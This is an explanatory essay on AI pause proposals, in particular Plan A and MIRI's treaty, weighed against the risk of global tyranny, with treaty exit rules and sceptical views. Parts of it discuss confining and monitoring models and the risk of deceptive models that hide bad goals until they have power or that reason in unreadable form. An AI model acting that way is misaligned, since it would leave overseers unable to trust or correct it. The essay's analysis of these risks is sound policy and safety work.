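This is slow only compared with an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors so fast that decades of progress take months. In the plan's forecasts, the economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032 or 2033, and governments use tradable compute permits to keep the economy from more than doubling in any year. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. Everyone receives a dividend from the AI economy, which rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. thezvi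 finds these forecasts too optimistic but thinks the plan would still work if growth were much slower.

The years of the pause are for alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals that their makers intend. The authors do not assume that expert-level models will be trustworthy at the start. They rely on keeping them confined:

- The data centres would have such slow outside connections that copying a model out would take decades.
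- Guards would search visitors for storage devices.
- AI systems from other companies and countries would watch the models and report anything suspicious to people.
- Testers would keep trying to break the defences, sometimes with models they had deliberately trained to misbehave.

Researchers would use these confined models to develop more honest ones, then put huge numbers of those to work on alignment. Ideally, the work would produce a new kind of AI that mathematicians could prove things about. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve the problem in ten years, but he finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could solve it in a few.

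In about 2040, once people are very sure of the result, they give AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons and other means of seizing power by force. Human leaders still make everyday policy. An intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards, but Alexander says that date was chosen to keep the story moving. By then the other dangers would be much smaller, and the world could wait until 2100 if the AI systems advised it.

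### Why this speed, and why not another plan

The proposal's main argument against going slower is that the agreement will probably collapse eventually. Alexander points to the nuclear treaty with Iran, which lasted barely two years, and to START and New START, the American–Russian arms treaties that broke down over Ukraine and expired in 2026. A secret project would also catch up after a decade or so. Better chips and algorithms would gradually let people train dangerous models on a university department's hardware, and inspectors could not find every cluster of that size. Alexander adds that a long delay leaves the world exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters that AI might help prevent.

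These reasons favour a limit of one or two decades, but not 2040 in particular. The START treaties lasted about thirty years, nearly three times as long as Plan A would need. If an AI agreement could last that long, it would allow a slower schedule, at least until secret projects and cheap hardware became a problem.

Plan A is compared with four alternatives. In one of them, Plan D, the United States simply races to develop AI. Kokotajlo fears that this would lead to mass unemployment, a world war, bioweapons attacks, rule by whoever controls the strongest AI or, worst of all, AI that nobody controls.

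In Plan C the United States uses its lead over China to do safety work. MIRI puts that lead at about six months, and Kokotajlo thinks alignment will probably take more than a year. A clever model with bad goals might hide them until it was too late, so researchers could not rely on waiting for faults to appear and then fixing them. They would probably also have to start over several times with a different design.

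Plan B would lengthen the American lead by sabotaging China's programme and others. It would gain time but cause open hostility between two nuclear powers, and whoever ran the American project would have no rival to restrain them.

The authors are much more sympathetic to Plan S, a full shutdown. One of them wrote in the discussion that it "might even be better than Plan A." They prefer Plan A because a shutdown would be harder to get governments to accept and would probably break down too, after years without better AI to use for safety research.

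A commenter proposed guarding against a breakdown by destroying the chip factories and their equipment, which might take ten to twenty years to rebuild. An author replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make cheating more rewarding. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips could be decisive in a world without advanced chips, whereas it matters little when everyone else has hundreds of millions.

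Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers learn a great deal from American ones, so a slowdown in America would also slow China. Early rules might require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and no more than 20% for research.

### Whether the safety research would find the right answers

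Nate Soares of MIRI called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but doubted it would work. In a comment that thezvi reproduces, he wrote that "humans working with AIs on alignment are likely to converge on wrong answers." Soares suspects that the honest answer is to stop, because nothing like present methods can produce a safe superintelligence. He thinks people who had come that far would be unlikely to listen. He hopes Plan A might produce enough evidence to persuade world leaders to switch to a shutdown.

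One co-author has answered a similar doubt from another reader, writing that if alignment took longer than expected, the story would be much the same but take more years. The co-author added that if the confinement could not hold expert-level models, governments would have to pause at a lower level of capability. 80,000 Hours likewise reports that the pause may continue indefinitely if nobody has solved the problem.

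This is a good answer if researchers know they have failed, but Soares worries that they will wrongly think they have succeeded. Kokotajlo's own argument against a short pause is that a clever model could hide its faults. That applies to a long pause too, because researchers would be relying on such models to tell them when the work was finished. The stated reasons for not going slower would add to the pressure, since a government that expected the agreement to collapse, or a secret project to catch up, would be tempted to accept a safety case that was merely promising.

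Publication would help because critics in many countries could examine the evidence. The authors also hope that years of experience with expert-level models will teach people how far to trust them. They are less sure about questions that no experiment can settle, such as which values a superintelligence should have. One of them conceded that making AI systems good at philosophy may be very difficult and said he wished they had thought about it more carefully.

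### Selective optimism

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who criticised drafts of Plan A, wrote a critique called *Selective Optimism*. By thezvi's account, he sees the plan as an optimistic forecast that makes it hard for readers to tell which parts are goals and which are there only for realism. Ngo would have left out the dates and given AI systems power more slowly. He also expects AI to change the economy less quickly than the plan forecasts, and thinks it gives too much weight to the race with China.

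Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirations from the forecasts. He defended the emphasis on China by saying that people in Washington already think in those terms. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, repeated Ngo's criticism and added that so much detail can make a story seem more coherent than it is. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Eisenhower's remark that plans are worthless but planning is everything, and agrees that events will never follow the plan exactly.

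The supplement helps with Ngo's complaint about clarity but does not justify the story's optimism. The story assumes that American leaders choose well, so it can show what good choices might lead to but gives no evidence that leaders would make them. Alexander says it accounts for these choices partly by imagining AI forecasters so reliable that voters and politicians follow their advice. That would be an extraordinary change in politics, and much of the later story depends on it.

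The authors are more pessimistic when they give numbers. They put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks that even if it happened, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

### Stored compute

Plan A holds back algorithmic progress while chip factories keep running. If the agreement collapsed, an intelligence explosion would have far more hardware available than if the agreement had never been signed. Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry tinder.

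According to one of the plan's supplements, the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033. Davidson calculates that it would grow another hundredfold by 2040. The authors estimate that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The first hundredfold increase would therefore make it about 25 times faster, and the two together would make it about 625 times faster.

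| If the agreement collapses in | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion compared with 2030 | Time for a year's progress at the 2030 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 12 months |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 625 | 14 hours |

A cheater could also start using all the published methods that the Consortium had banned. Davidson thinks this would make the pause less stable, because a government that feared losing everything within a week would be tempted to move first.

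The last row of the table is hard to believe. Some experiments take a week however many chips one has, as a reader pointed out under the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. But an explosion that lasted two months instead of fourteen hours would still leave very little time to react. How much this matters depends on how dangerous a race would have been anyway. Someone who thinks a race is 99% likely to kill everyone loses little if it goes faster, but for someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could create the danger it was supposed to prevent.

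Davidson raised this problem when he read a draft of the paper. The proposed solution is to make the growth reversible. If either country caught the other cheating, it would be able to destroy the other's new data centres, and both would be left with about as much compute as they had before the deal. Davidson doubts that either government would go through with it, because it would also be destroying much of its own economy.

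He would instead begin by banning new data centres and chip factories and letting algorithms improve slowly. But this might make the models harder to supervise. With plenty of compute, developers can use large models that reason in readable text, whereas more efficient models might reason in strings of numbers that nobody can follow. Better algorithms would also leak to secret projects. The authors therefore prefer to rely on chips rather than better algorithms, though one of them specified that this holds for a reversible agreement backed by the threat of destruction.

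Davidson is not sure which approach is safer, but he leans towards starting with algorithms because that choice would be easier to reverse. Governments could build more data centres if efficient models proved too hard to understand, but they would be very reluctant to demolish data centres and factories that had become the basis of their economies.

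## The case that a global regime could become a permanent tyranny

MIRI's treaty and Plan A would both let a few governments stop anyone on Earth from building more advanced AI. Some people who think AI is dangerous still oppose such plans, because whoever held that power might never give it up. Much of their case comes from two works that predate today's AI systems. In one, a philosopher asks what it would take to survive a sufficiently dangerous invention, and in the other, an economist warns that trying to survive it this way might be worse than the danger.

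### What a vulnerable world would require

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom asks readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A ban on physics research would only delay the discovery. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, governments might end up confiscating glass, raiding homes and executing people on the spot for owning the wrong materials.

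Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

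The remedy depends on who could use the technology. If any individual could destroy a city, and one person in a million would do so despite any threat of punishment, the police would have to stop all of these roughly 8,000 people worldwide in advance. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around the neck, software interprets the recordings, and officers intervene when it flags something suspicious. At $140 a person each year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output.

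Policing citizens would not help if the danger came from states, for example if a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first. Bostrom mentions AI as a possible source of such a weapon. Protection against states would require global governance strong enough to bind governments that had powerful reasons to refuse. Some inventions would require both policing and global governance. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a country that declined to watch its citizens because its constitution protected their privacy would put everyone else in danger. Under the hypothesis, the global authority would not have to be legitimate, and one superpower that could impose its will in an emergency would be enough.

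Bostrom makes no overall judgment about whether to build a surveillance system or a world government, but he describes the dangers of both. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority control every part of life. If a pernicious ideology captured a world government, the new rulers might never let anyone try an alternative. Governments could not wait for an emergency to build a surveillance system, because building it would take years and the warning might come only days or hours ahead. They would have to build it early and keep it on standby, which Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". Safeguards might help, such as requiring several independent parties to approve each use, but he leaves open how well they would work in practice. He also thinks a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one during a crisis.

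In the meantime, he suggests narrower measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and better tracking of their equipment. Chip registers and data centre inspections are similarly narrow, as long as dangerous AI needs thousands of chips. If a home computer were ever enough, AI would be like the bomb made of glass, and containing it would take something close to the Panopticon.

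### Why past tyrannies ended

In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited, Bryan Caplan (2008) asks whether a totalitarian government could take over the world and stay in power. Totalitarian rulers demand obedience and also try to remake people into willing servants. The chapter opens with the twentieth-century governments of Russia, Germany, China and other countries, which killed over 100 million civilians.

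The economist Caplan points out in extracts posted on the blog Econlib (2005) that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years before it lost the war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Communist rule there ended in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began to open up the economy. Caplan asks whether these endings were inevitable or lucky.

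Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6* argues that a regime's survival depends mostly on who succeeds its founders. Revolutions bring bloodthirsty true believers to power, and prospects remain bleak until the whole founding generation has died, but their successors often have doubts. A regime could try to prevent those doubts by cutting future leaders off from the outside world, but it would then fall behind its rivals, so it has to let them see freer countries as long as any exist.

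A world government would have no rivals to keep up with. Building on Caplan's argument, the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy adds that no foreign army could overthrow a global tyranny and no freer society could set an example, as the West did for people in the Soviet bloc. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people harmed by a world government's policies could not move away.

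Caplan therefore sees any movement towards world government as the main political danger, and any technology that solves the problem of succession as the main technological danger. In another extract, posted on Econlib (2008), he warns that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for a world government that turns totalitarian. He estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. This estimate covers every route to such a government. Spread evenly, the chance of one emerging is about half a percent per century, and Caplan says he has never lost a night's sleep over it.

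Three regimes are a small sample for a general historical rule. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice, even though it borders a far richer and freer South Korea. Caplan explains why rivals make a tyranny harder to sustain, but rivals do not guarantee that it will end.

The leaders of a global AI regime could always claim that someone was building a superintelligence in secret, and use that threat to justify their powers, as dictators often use a foreign enemy. This weakens a reason for hope offered by a reader of the 2005 extracts, who argued that a world government would have no foreign enemy to point to.

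### The argument applied to AI

In 2023 longtermists, forecasters and activists debated whether to pause AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, everyone involved considered AI dangerous, but they could not agree on what a pause was, whether it was possible or whether it would help. Opponents of a long pause, in that debate and since, have combined Caplan's worry with claims about how hard AI is to contain. Put together, their argument has five premises:

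1. One uncontrolled project anywhere could build a superintelligence, so a halt has to cover every country.
2. Whoever enforces the halt must be strong enough to overcome any government that refuses.
3. Nobody outside such an enforcer could defeat it, shelter its opponents or show that another system works better.
4. Governments tend to keep the powers they gain in an emergency, especially when nobody can prove that the emergency is over.
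5. A tyranny that nobody could remove would be an existential catastrophe, as final as extinction and possibly worse.

If all five are true, a halt replaces one existential risk with another, and its supporters have to show that the new risk is smaller.

A weaker pause would not necessarily be safer. Opponents expect that if only some countries stopped, the least cautious researchers would move to the others or work for them remotely. Safety researchers in the countries that paused would have to test their ideas on old models, which may not share the faults of new ones. Hardware would also keep improving. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every two and a half years. At that rate it would grow 16-fold in a ten-year pause and 256-fold in a twenty-year one, and developers could use the extra power as soon as the pause ended.

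MIRI's draft would close many of the gaps in a pause by seeking to cover every country and by restricting research on chips and algorithms, but these features make opponents fear a tyranny. They believe a pause would do harm if it were easy to evade, and would concentrate too much power if it were effective.

### Whether enforcement needs a world government

For now, a halt could cover most of the world's computing power without a world government. Plan A estimates that the United States and China have 88% of it, and other countries would find it hard to build large data centres without chips from the existing supply chain. Under MIRI's draft, the two governments would keep their own armies, laws and courts, and either could veto any decision. Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to join once they understand the risks, encouraged by incentives such as access to AI infrastructure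 and, if necessary, pressured by economic sanctions.

The proposal also calls for a coalition able to "sufficiently suppress" AI development wherever a government refuses, and its draft allows members to bomb a data centre as a last resort. No small country could resist the United States and China acting together. The claim that the enforcer must be able to overcome any state is therefore true of the draft for nearly every country. It is not true for the two that matter most, the United States and China, because neither could force the other to comply without risking a nuclear war.

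Opponents doubt that such a loose arrangement could last. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, even though most lose revenue to them. A country that developed advanced AI while others held back might gain far more than any tax haven, perhaps becoming richer than the rest of the world combined. As AI became cheaper to develop, more countries would be able to do this.

Part of this argument rests on a comparison with the human brain. The researcher Joseph Carlsmith suggests that about 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain. A thirty-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so the total is about 10²⁴ operations. MIRI's draft sets its ceiling on training at the same number, and a training run of that size costs around a million dollars. Nobody knows how to train a human-level AI with so little computation, and the brain may be a poor guide to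 what a computer needs. But if it is possible, someone may eventually find out how.

The price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945. If governments made chips so scarce that they cost ten times as much, progress at that pace would cancel the increase in seven to ten years. MIRI proposes to slow this progress by restricting research on chips, but inspectors would still have to look for smaller and smaller clusters as the decades passed. The objection is therefore much stronger against a halt of fifty years than against one of five or ten.

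One reply is that governments would never create a police state to maintain a pause, because most people would rather end the pause if that were the only way to keep it going. This is plausible where voters can remove their leaders, but less so in closed autocracies, which are home to about a quarter of the world's population and whose governments might welcome an international duty to watch their citizens.

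Fear of a new technology has led careful thinkers to extreme conclusions before. Between 1945 and 1948 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, famous for opposing the First World War, argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of nuclear weapons. He thought the alternative was a nuclear war that might destroy civilisation. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, but no nuclear war followed, and Russell later changed his mind.

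### What nuclear and chemical inspections show

Two international agencies are good evidence that governments can accept intrusive inspections for decades without creating a tyranny. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has inspected military and industrial sites since 1997, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared. Neither agency has an army or can punish a state by itself, and neither has come close to governing the world.

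These agencies have also survived serious failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and now have nuclear weapons, and North Korea tested its first bomb three years after announcing its withdrawal. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, and its air force killed dozens of people with sarin in 2017. Other countries condemned these acts and imposed sanctions but did not create a stronger enforcer, partly because the world could tolerate a few violations.

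Advocates of a halt think even one violation would be unacceptable if it produced a superintelligence. An AI agency as lenient as existing agencies would therefore be too lenient for them, and a much stricter one would have no precedent. Existing agencies are a more useful model for people who want to slow AI down, since they could accept small violations as long as inspectors found the large ones in time.

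Chips also have many more uses than uranium. In large quantities, uranium is useful mainly for bombs and electricity, so inspectors can guard the fuel without checking what anyone does with the electricity. A data centre can store a hospital's records, render a film studio's effects or carry out a dangerous training run. Opponents of strict chip controls fear that inspectors could tell these uses apart only by intruding on the people who use the chips.

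### Whether anyone could check the enforcer

As long as the United States and China remained separate powers, the world would still have the kind of rivals Caplan thinks matter. People could compare different systems, and at least some could move between them. The agency would control access to chips, but it would not run police forces, taxes or schools. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the problem, a regime seeking to last would first have to dominate much of the world, then eliminate its competitors abroad and its opponents at home. An agency that either of two hostile governments could paralyse would be a very weak starting point for this.

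The nearer danger is that governments would abuse the regime within their own borders. Officials who decide who may use large amounts of computing power could withhold it from a political rival, a newspaper or a university. Opponents of the regime consider this an especially bad time to create such powers, because leaders in many democracies are already weakening the courts and other institutions that restrain them. The United States and China might also stop restraining each other. Each would want the other's government to remain stable enough to honour the agreement, so it might say little about repression there or even help to put down unrest.

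That outcome would be several entrenched national tyrannies rather than a single world state. The rival states in Caplan's argument would still exist, but they would have less reason to act as rivals. The regime would also give its members more power if AI became more important. MIRI's draft would keep models near their present abilities, whereas under Plan A the licensed data centres would eventually run most of the economy, so control over them would be worth far more to a would-be dictator.

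### Whether a temporary halt would end

Scientists and governments have lifted some moratoriums quickly. In 1974 biologists agreed to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they soon resumed them under safety rules. In 2014 the American government stopped funding some research on making viruses more dangerous, and it lifted that pause three years later. Other temporary measures have become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down its oldest nuclear reactors for three months, then decided to give up nuclear power altogether. Many countries have banned human cloning without setting a date to reconsider.

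Opponents expect AI to follow the second pattern. Because an advanced model could hide its intentions, researchers may never be able to prove that one is safe. Governments might also keep extending a halt because they feared what developers would do with the computing power that had built up. After a few generations, people might come to see technological stagnation as natural.

These are strong reasons to think a halt could last much longer than its founders intended, but they do not show that it would become a tyranny. The bans on human cloning have lasted for decades without a police state, though few people have much to gain by breaking them. The temptation to break a halt on AI would be enormous, and enforcement would probably have to be harsher.

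An indefinite halt would also do harm even if it remained entirely democratic. More capable AI might cure diseases and make people much richer, and everyone who died while waiting would miss those benefits. Supporters of a halt accept this loss to avoid extinction, but it gives people who consider extinction unlikely a reason to oppose an indefinite halt.

### How to weigh tyranny against extinction

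The philosopher Toby Ord counts permanent tyranny as an existential risk because, as 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* explains, humanity would survive in an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia" but future generations would lose any chance of a good future. Some opponents of strict controls argue that such a world could be worse than no world at all if it contained enough suffering.

Even if extinction and permanent tyranny are equally bad, their probabilities matter. If a treaty lowered the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, it would be worthwhile on this measure alone unless it raised the chance of permanent tyranny by more than five percentage points. Caplan's 5% estimate covers world tyranny from any cause over a thousand years, so it doesn't show how much an AI treaty would add to the risk.

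People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone can therefore accept most of the argument and still want a halt. For those who put that risk at 1%, even a modest increase in the chance of tyranny could outweigh the treaty's benefits. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but think the present course creates more.

Extinction is certain to be permanent, but many regimes that people expected to last have fallen. This is a reason to worry somewhat less about tyranny, unless technology removes the weaknesses that brought down earlier tyrannies.

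### Exit rules

The most practical answer to the fear of a permanent regime is to decide in advance how it ends. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines how a treaty capping training compute might raise its cap in stages or expire. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed, that some weaker AI developers remain outside the treaty, and that no member can switch off another's chips.

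Finke surveyed nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties and found none that set conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. Most of their exit rules cover countries that want to leave early. The 1991 START treaty is perhaps the closest precedent. It was to last fifteen years and could be extended five years at a time. Either side could leave with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty had endangered its supreme interests. New START, its eventual successor, had a ten-year term that could be extended once by up to five years, and either side could leave with three months' notice.

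Finke uses personal judgment to rate seven ways of ending or loosening an AI agreement against four criteria. The most important is accuracy, or how well a rule tracks whether the danger has passed. The others, in descending order of importance, are how much freedom each country keeps to act on its own judgment (sovereignty), how easily everyone can verify that a rule's condition has been met, and how well similar rules have worked before.

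| Rule for ending or loosening the limits | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule; all members must agree | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No harmful AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
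| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Members set the conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A fixed time limit gives the clearest protection against an endless regime, but it has little to do with whether AI has become safe. Companies that expected the treaty to lapse could spend its final years preparing to race. Progress in safety is a better guide to when the limits should end, but members would have to agree on how to measure it. They might ask a council of experts, set a list of technical problems to solve, or require a model that resists determined attempts to misuse it. A record free of AI incidents would be easier to check, though someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause one deliberately.

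Finke recommends combining a time limit with a right to withdraw. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for allowing further development. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse, and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre. That would give members a chance to respond if an outsider began to catch up. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

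Under this plan, the restrictions would expire after five years, and governments would have to negotiate again to extend them. But if they then agreed to keep the limits until certain conditions were met, the limits could last indefinitely, because researchers may never learn how to control a superintelligence. Preventing an endless regime would then depend on the right to withdraw, which Finke would keep only while outsiders posed a threat. A stronger safeguard would be to make every later phase expire too unless members voted to renew it.

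Renewal votes can fail as a safeguard because members may make a treaty permanent or stop participating before it expires. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a term of 25 years, but its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. The United States and Russia extended New START, but Russia suspended its participation before the treaty ran out. Withdrawal clauses also have a mixed record. The United States used one in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and build missile defences, but many governments still do not accept that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty lawfully.

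A right to leave also offers little protection if the consequences of leaving are too severe. MIRI's terms, under which a departing country gives up its large chip clusters and may still face attack, make sense if a single defector could kill everyone. But under those terms, a government that came to see the regime as oppressive could formally withdraw and still remain under its control. Finke's easier exit reduces that danger but would let any major power end the agreement within months.

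The treaty's expiry date would have to apply to the equipment as well as the legal text. If the cameras, chip registers and remote controls stayed in place after the treaty lapsed, any government that held them could keep using them without its former partners watching.

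## The case for managing AI without a global regime

Many people oppose international control without expecting it to become a tyranny. Some think the danger is too remote, or superintelligence too limited, to justify such control. Others take the danger seriously but would rely on better defences, on an American lead over China, or on the threat that rivals would sabotage any attempt to dominate the world through AI. These groups disagree with each other almost as much as with MIRI, and several would accept some controls on chips.

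### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI normal in the way that electricity and the internet are, so they expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. New methods can arrive suddenly, but they make little difference until people turn them into products and organisations change how they work. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

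Slow adoption is a better argument about jobs than about catastrophes, since a terrorist could use AI without waiting for industry to adopt it. On catastrophes, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a distinction between intelligence and power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors but far more powerful, because they have better knowledge and tools. They regard AI as one more tool and see no useful sense in which it will be more intelligent than people who work with it.

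Opponents of a global regime accept that AI will keep becoming more capable, but deny that capable systems must end up with dangerous amounts of power. An organisation can limit what a system has access to, monitor its actions and install automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other hazardous machinery. It can also test the system in minor jobs first. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would switch it off long before they let it run a factory.

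A deceptive system might pass minor tests and misbehave only once it had real power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem, and point out that defenders can examine the system's internals and use other AI systems to catch it. MIRI thinks nobody can read a model's goals from its internals reliably enough to catch such a system. This disagreement matters more to the case for a treaty than the argument about definitions of intelligence, and research could eventually settle it.

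The two sides also disagree about what to do in the meantime. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such numbers have no foundation. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but there are no past AI takeovers to count, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. Their warning against false precision is fair, but refusing to estimate the risk does not avoid the choice, because unrestricted development also exposes people to a danger that many of them reasonably refuse to accept.

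### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits who can obtain powerful AI, including licences for developers and bans on open-weight models. They expect such policies to become harsher over time, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. If only a few companies could supply models, one flaw might affect thousands of products at once, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Few outsiders would have enough access to study the models' safety.

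They would focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to limit the harm when something goes wrong. Many of their proposals, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, would help whether or not superintelligence is possible. Others, such as open models and competing regulators, would prevent a few companies from gaining too much power but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They acknowledge this trade-off, recommend these measures cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course.

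In a follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a policy needs especially strong justification if it acts before anyone has demonstrated the harm, burdens people who would not cause it, or bypasses the normal democratic process. MIRI's draft treaty clearly does the first two, though a ratified treaty would have gone through legislatures. Kapoor and Narayanan also ask supporters of strong controls where they would stop, such as whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or restrict researchers from moving abroad. MIRI has answered much of this by publishing its draft, but the draft's limits would have to tighten as algorithms improved.

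Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Chips are more comparable than they acknowledge, since few factories make them and a frontier training run needs many thousands. But Kapoor and Narayanan are right that hardware controls do little to stop others from matching a capability once someone has developed it. They estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of widely available ones, and call chip export controls a "modest intervention" that cannot keep dangerous abilities from spreading for long.

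That gap is a strong objection to letting a few approved companies advance while everyone else waits. It is a weaker objection to a halt, because the leaders would stop too and there would be nothing more capable to copy. A halt would still have the problem that training keeps getting cheaper.

### What the sceptics say after the results of 2026

AI has advanced much faster than many sceptics expected. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls that in 2022 a group of forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI won gold in July 2025. In 2026 AI systems found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software, and a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams sympathises with sceptics such as Narayanan, but thinks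 their best arguments show only that change will be slower and less extreme than others predict, not that it will go in a different direction.

The normal-technology view allows for sudden improvements in methods, so mathematical results do not directly test it. A proof does not require a clinical trial or a change in how a hospital works. Faster AI research is a harder case for the view because it might shorten every later step.

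Narayanan (2026) became more explicit about this in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers. He defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and gave the example of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. He said he took the possibility seriously but was not losing sleep over it.

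In September, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its work AI was doing, Narayanan argued that automating tasks is different from automating the whole research process. He expects people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks, and so to stay in control. That control could break down with "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), a closed loop that no longer needs people. He called this loop a more important and practical target for regulation than compute thresholds.

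That concession is important because Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the risks of AI come mainly from how people deploy it, so the speed of research was not directly relevant. A rule against closed-loop research would apply inside the laboratory, before any deployment. Narayanan has not proposed an international regime to enforce such a rule. But if closed-loop research is dangerous in California, it is also dangerous in Beijing, and satellites cannot show how much of the research people still do.

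The condition has not been met. Narayanan notes that Anthropic's chart puts the highest level of automation at 0%. But research is already speeding up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two, according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful. If people's role in AI research shrinks gradually, it may be hard to say when AI has begun to improve itself without them.

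Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If those predictions clearly failed, that would weaken their claim that most areas of life leave little room for superhuman ability. They would also need to reconsider if organisations quickly began handing consequential decisions to AI without the long testing they expect.

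### Why superintelligence might not be all-powerful

The journalist Timothy B. Lee objects to Plan A for a different reason. He does not think superintelligence implies "near-omnipotence," and, as thezvi quotes him, he found the plan so implausible that he was "not sure where to start." Lee says people who share his view and people who don't find each other's intuitions baffling. thezvi disagrees but admits he has not found an argument that would convince Lee.

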